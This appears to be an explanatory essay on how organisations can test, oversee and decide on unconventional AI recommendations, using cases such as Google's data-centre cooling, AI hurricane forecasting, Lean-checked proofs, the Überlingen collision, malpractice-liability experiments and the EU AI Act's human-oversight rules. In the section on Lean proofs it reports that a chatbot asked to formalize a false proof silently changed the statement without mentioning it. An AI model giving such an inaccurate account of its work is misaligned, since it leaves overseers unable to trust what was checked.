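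Without fixed rules, a supporter can wait for a lucky month. Suppose a worthless change has a 10% chance of looking successful in any one month. If the team can declare success after any month that looks good, it has a 47% chance of doing so within six months. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by ending the trial after a bad first week. People may need time to learn a new way of working. In the kitchen game, the share of players who followed the best tip doubled over four rounds.

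A team can run a successful trial and still miss a serious danger. If a plan badly harms one patient in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that a trial with 100 patients will include no cases of harm. The team would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The next stage therefore needs limits, such as keeping daytime appointments for frail patients. Once the new hours are routine, the clinic can leave a few patients on the old timetable for comparison.

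### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and DeepMind developed an AI system that at first only recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to act on each recommendation. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. DeepMind announced the result as a 40% cut in the cooling bill.

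Two of the people behind the project report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) that operators later said they had learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment instead of less. The advice may have worked, although running fewer machines sounds more efficient, because the power a fan needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed can therefore move as much air as one at full speed for about a quarter of the power.

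The operators also complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make the same savings without them. Google then let it control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it works as follows:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
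3. The system discards actions it has low confidence in, and picks the one that should use least energy within safety limits set by the operators.
4. A separate control system at the data centre checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn the AI off at any time and go back to the ordinary rules.

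Gamble and Gao write that Google limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The system improved energy efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later, while its training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Google planned to widen the limits as the technology matured.

These are the company's own figures, and they compare the AI with the data centres' past performance, so other changes may have contributed. It is also unclear how much of the gap between 30% and the earlier 40% comes from the tighter limits, since the two figures may not measure the same thing.

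The automatic system later surprised its operators by learning to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Under the earlier arrangement, someone would have had to approve that idea before anyone tried it, but now the operators approved the limits and the system could try anything within them. This arrangement suits cooling because sensors show within minutes if a room is getting too warm. It would suit hiring much less, since a bad choice may take a year to show.

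A proposal that worked at one site still needs testing at the next. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at two other sites, with savings of about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one site as a university's cooling plant and the other as a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. It notes that commercial buildings are harder to cool efficiently because demand changes as people come and go. The experiments compared the AI directly with the existing controls, which is a stricter test than a comparison with past years.

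### A track record in hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to test without acting on them. A forecast doesn't affect the storm, and within days everyone can see where the storm went. Forecasters can therefore learn nearly everything about a new model's accuracy by running it alongside the old ones. A team can't learn as much this way about a plan that works by changing what people do.

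The US National Hurricane Center worked with Google DeepMind on an AI model and tried it out during the 2025 season. The model relies on patterns in past weather, whereas older models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the centre and its partners tested the new AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the season, they began to consult the AI models alongside their other guidance.

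DeepMind's model had the lowest overall error in predicting the paths of Atlantic storms that year, ahead of the centre's official forecast. This is according to data that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, shared with Michigan Public (2025). Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the model also gave the best forecasts of storm strength for most periods. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October, the model's predicted track was comparable to or slightly better than the official one, according to slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model again had the best track forecasts in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific.

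Hogsett nevertheless says that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. That may hold over many years, but the track results for 2025 and most of the 2026 season contradict it. His better reason for keeping the older models is that they make different kinds of errors from the AI. If two forecasts have independent errors of the same typical size, the errors in their average are about 29% smaller. Forecasters also see the AI's output before they issue the official forecast, so some of its accuracy may now come from the AI.

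Two seasons are still a short record for judging rare storms. The 2025 Atlantic season had 13 tropical storms and 5 hurricanes, according to the centre's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). A model can produce thousands of forecasts from these storms, but forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors. Forecasters have good reason to trust the model on a typical track, but less on a kind of storm that neither season produced.

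### Proofs a computer can check

Some proposals can be checked mechanically, so their strangeness hardly matters. If an AI suggests a bizarre delivery schedule, a simple program can check that every parcel arrives on time and no driver works more than eight hours. Mathematics has the strictest version of such a check, in which the programming language Lean verifies every step of a proof and rejects the whole proof if one step doesn't follow.

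On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them generated by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

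A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. One of the three contained a sign error, and the other two depended on that manuscript. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if the argument had been formalized. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

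If a result has no formal proof, someone with the right expertise has to read the argument, and such people are scarce. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof in Lean. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

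Even a Lean proof may confirm less than readers assume. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to turn a false proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The false proof rewrote the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, although the original equals 1. The chatbot used the correct form, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance therefore did not confirm the written argument.

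They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem differently from the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

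A team that relies on a mechanical check therefore has to ask exactly what the computer checked. In mathematics, a person must still confirm that the statement in Lean is the intended one, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The program that approves the delivery schedule checks the schedule only against the rules someone gave it. If nobody wrote down that the bridge closes on Sundays, the program can approve a schedule that requires crossing it that day.

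### Understanding what already works

Mathematicians generally believe the Navier-Stokes proof, but so far they have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", though it could help the field after serious rewriting. A team can be in the same position with a plan that passed its trial. It can use the plan but can't easily tell when the plan will stop working or whether it will work elsewhere.

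A team can learn from an AI by studying many examples of its choices. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. They tested whether four top grandmasters could learn these concepts. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and then tried new ones. All four improved. With so few players, the size of the effect is uncertain, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the experiment suggests that people can grasp at least some ideas that a program found on its own, even when the program can't explain them.

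Go players have had longer to learn from AI. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions after programs such as AlphaGo surpassed humans, and they also played more moves that nobody had played before. Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions, since they compared different periods and other things could have changed too.

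The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* summarises a second study, which examined nearly 750,000 moves and found that professionals made better decisions when they played in ways that AI programs suggested. The improvement could come from understanding or from memory. A player who has memorised the program's first 30 moves will play them well, but may not know how to respond when an opponent does something unusual on the 31st. The grandmasters' results are better evidence of understanding because the final positions were new to them.

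The clinic's managers can test their own understanding in the same way. If they think evenings worked because most patients have daytime jobs, they should expect Saturdays to work too. After the trial, they could predict how many patients will miss Saturday appointments, then open one Saturday a month. If patients miss more appointments than predicted, the managers have kept a good timetable but still don't know why it works.

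### When no safe test exists

Even when a company can't try a proposal temporarily, such as selling its only factory, it can often test the assumption behind it. If the AI's plan depends on an outside supplier matching the factory's quality, the company can order 500 units and inspect them. It can also simulate the sale using its own accounts. A simulation can expose a plan that fails even on its own assumptions, but a good result proves little if the simulation and the plan contain the same mistake.

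If the team can't test a proposal, it may be able to pay for the option to reverse it. Suppose the evening plan requires a long lease, so the clinic can't run a trial of a few weeks. For an extra 10, the landlord will let the clinic leave early, which cuts the loss from 50 to 15. Adopting the plan is then worth (0.32 × 100) − (0.68 × 15) − 10, or 11.8 on average, compared with −2 without the early exit.

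If a proposal could cause severe harm and the team can neither test it first nor back out later, the team should usually refuse, unless refusing is also dangerous. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of dying tonight under the present treatment, and an AI suggests a rare diagnosis and a drug for it. The drug would lower the risk to 10% if the diagnosis is right and raise it to 35% if it is wrong, and the laboratory result will take two days. Since the possible gain is 20 percentage points and the possible loss is 5, the drug is worth giving if the diagnosis is more than 20% likely. A doctor who thinks it is 32% likely should therefore give the drug, even though she thinks the AI is probably wrong. She should also decide beforehand which symptoms would make her stop it.

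## Who has the last word and who carries the blame

The doctor who gives her patient the drug needs authority to do so and may have to defend herself if the patient dies. Questions of authority and blame can decide how people respond to an unusual recommendation before anyone weighs its merits. In 2002, confusion about authority contributed to a mid-air collision.

### The collision at Überlingen

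On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells a crew to climb or descend if a collision is close. TCAS follows fixed rules and is much simpler than a modern AI, but its instructions can contradict a person's in the same way. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructed the last 43 seconds:

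1. With 43 seconds left, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, as the Tupolev's pilots began to descend, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed.
3. A copilot sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots, with no official role on the flight, pointed out that TCAS said to climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.
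4. The controller, who knew nothing of the TCAS instructions, repeated his order.
5. With 13 seconds left, the Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending on TCAS's instruction. The controller did not hear them.
6. With 8 seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot pointed this out too, but the plane kept descending.

The planes collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

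The planes would probably not have collided if both crews had relied on the controller or both had relied on TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing to change height, and if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one plane would have climbed while the other descended.

The Tupolev's written instructions did not clearly settle the conflict. Its manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction but also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The guide used in the crew's training described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control and warned that pilots might respond too slowly out of "fear of later scrutiny by authorities".

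Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, gave TCAS priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Albright (2012) points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US rules already gave it priority. He also describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. The two planes were carrying 677 people.

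The priority rule is workable because TCAS has a narrow task, telling a crew to climb or descend. It also had a track record, since US airliners had carried it for about a decade. The crews had about 35 seconds after its first instruction, too little time to work out which source was right. Most importantly, TCAS coordinates the two planes, so a pilot who does the opposite of its instruction may steer into the path of a plane that is following its own.

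The clinic's decision about evening appointments is very different. The managers have weeks to check the AI's proposal, the AI has no record of running clinics, and nobody is in danger if they decline. A rule requiring them to obey the AI would have none of those advantages.

### When disagreeing has a personal cost

Like pilots, people in other jobs worry about later scrutiny. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who faces an extra penalty for going against a recommendation and turning out to be wrong. For example, a judge might face public anger if she releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice and he commits a crime. She would face less anger if the algorithm had also recommended release.

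Suppose a doctor must either order a test or send a patient home. Let *c* be the cost of an unnecessary test, *m* the cost of missing an illness, and *k* the doctor's extra personal cost if she misses it after an AI recommended the test. By the earlier threshold formula, going home is best for the patient if the chance of illness is no higher than

*c* / (*c* + *m*).

To protect herself as well, she will send him home only if it is no higher than

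*c* / (*c* + *m* + *k*).

With *c* = 1, *m* = 9 and *k* = 10, her threshold falls from 10% to 5%. If she thinks the patient has a 7% chance of being ill after considering the AI's advice, she will order a test that he would be better off without. Telling her more about the AI's accuracy would not solve the problem, because she has not misjudged it.

Following the AI too often also wastes what people know. In the paper's simplest example, the person and the AI each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the risky choice is wrong if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person alone is wrong 25% of the time. A person who makes the best use of the AI's yes-or-no recommendation is wrong 12.5% of the time. But someone so afraid of deviating that she always copies the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the same as a person deciding alone.

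McLaughlin and Spiess propose three changes to the advice:

- The AI should give the recommendation that people are afraid to contradict less often, and only when the evidence for it is stronger.
- It should be able to answer "don't know", which tells people that the case is close and leaves them free to use their own information.
- If it normally shows a risk score, it should sometimes withhold the score in borderline cases, because people may treat even a middling score as an instruction.

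These proposals come from a mathematical model, and the paper does not test them on real decision-makers. The hiring managers and judges described earlier overrode algorithms too often, so fear of deviating from the algorithm's advice is not always the strongest influence. Withholding uncertain advice could also hide an unlikely idea that is worth a small test, so the AI could list such ideas separately instead.

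An unconventional proposal can also make people afraid both to reject it and to accept it. If they reject it, they may have to explain why they ignored the AI, and if they accept it, why they abandoned normal practice.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether people blame a doctor more for accepting or for rejecting an AI's advice. A representative sample of 2,000 US adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability.

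*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. It included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, first study | US adults, second study | German adults | German doctors |
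|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The second paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

When the AI recommended the standard dose, every group judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, participants in the first study judged accepting it slightly more favorably, and those in the second judged the two choices about equally reasonable. A doctor therefore can't count on jurors to judge her more kindly for rejecting an AI's unconventional proposal and giving standard care. A team should not reject such a proposal just because refusing feels legally safer.

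However, the experiment does not show that accepting the AI's advice is safe. In the versions where the doctor rejected the advice, it would have been right, so participants may have been reacting to hindsight as well as to the AI's authority. They also heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest use of AI for now is as a "confirmatory tool". Liability requires harm, so a doctor who is convinced that a dose is dangerous should not give it for the sake of a slightly better rating.

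Disagreeing with an AI carries a clearer penalty when it has raised an alarm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. Participants acted as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. These were the results for the brain case:

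| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of an AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

This penalty is an example of the personal cost in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Suppose a radiologist correctly dismisses 99 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real warning. A jury will hear only about the mistake. She can protect herself by ordering more scans for everyone the AI flags, but the patients and the hospital bear the cost. A team that rejects an AI's warning should therefore record its reasons at the time, along with how often such warnings have been false.

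Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may also reduce the blame. In a follow-up experiment reported in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 mock jurors (AJMC, 2026) considered a radiologist who missed bleeding that an AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when she read the scan once, with the AI's result, but only 53% did when she read it first without the result and then again with it. Reading twice takes more time, but it lets the radiologist form her own judgment first.

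### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to protect people's ability to disagree with an AI. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them safely.

Two of the requirements are especially relevant to counterintuitive recommendations. The system must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

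These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

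Article 14 gives people the power to override, but it can't ensure that they use it well. The trained doctors in Pakistan had that power too, yet planted errors still lowered their scores.

### Real and nominal authority

There are good reasons to give people the final decision. They may know things the AI doesn't, and they can consider goals that nobody gave it. Someone harmed by the decision can ask a person to explain it and can hold that person responsible. People may also investigate more carefully if their conclusions affect the decision. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans argued in 2020 that an organisation may therefore want to give a person authority even when an AI's choices fit the organisation's goals better.

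The main objection is that this authority may exist only on paper. If an employee has to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If she must also write a report whenever she disagrees, she will approve nearly all of them. Her approval then makes her responsible for decisions the AI has in effect made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. In 2022, the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable.

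This objection does not show that the AI should decide instead. An organisation can give the employee fewer cases, the underlying records and permission to disagree without penalty. It can also plant a few known errors and count how many she catches, which is more informative than her override rate.

### Rules for settling a disagreement

A team can choose among several rules for deciding who has the last word.

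| Who settles it | When the rule works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person who has seen the AI's advice | People have private information and time to use it | They may cling to their own answer or fear contradicting the AI |
| A second person who has not seen the AI's advice | Competent people often disagree about such cases | Everyone may share the same false assumption |
| The AI | The task is narrow, the record is strong and there is no time to deliberate | The AI may lack a decisive fact |
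| The AI, within limits that people set | Results appear quickly and people can reverse the action | The limits may leave out a danger |
| Whoever prefers the safer option | One kind of mistake is much worse than the other | The rule blocks many sound proposals |

The last rule suits a food company deciding whether to sell a batch that may be contaminated. Suppose an inspector and an AI each detect 80% of contaminated batches and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, with independent errors. If either can stop a sale, the company catches 96% of contaminated batches but throws away 19% of good ones. That much waste may be reasonable to prevent food poisoning.

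The same rule works badly for new ideas. If five managers can each veto a proposal, and each has a 30% chance of rejecting a sound one, about 17% of sound proposals survive. A team can reserve vetoes for irreversible steps and let one manager approve a small, safe trial. At the clinic, any manager could approve three months of evening appointments, while a five-year lease would need everyone's agreement.

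The team should choose its rule before it knows what the AI will recommend, or people will favour whichever rule gives the answer they want. It should also decide how it will judge the person who makes the final decision. If it reviews only the decisions that went badly, people will learn to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The clinic's managers could instead review ten randomly chosen decisions a month and ask whether each was reasonable given what people knew at the time.
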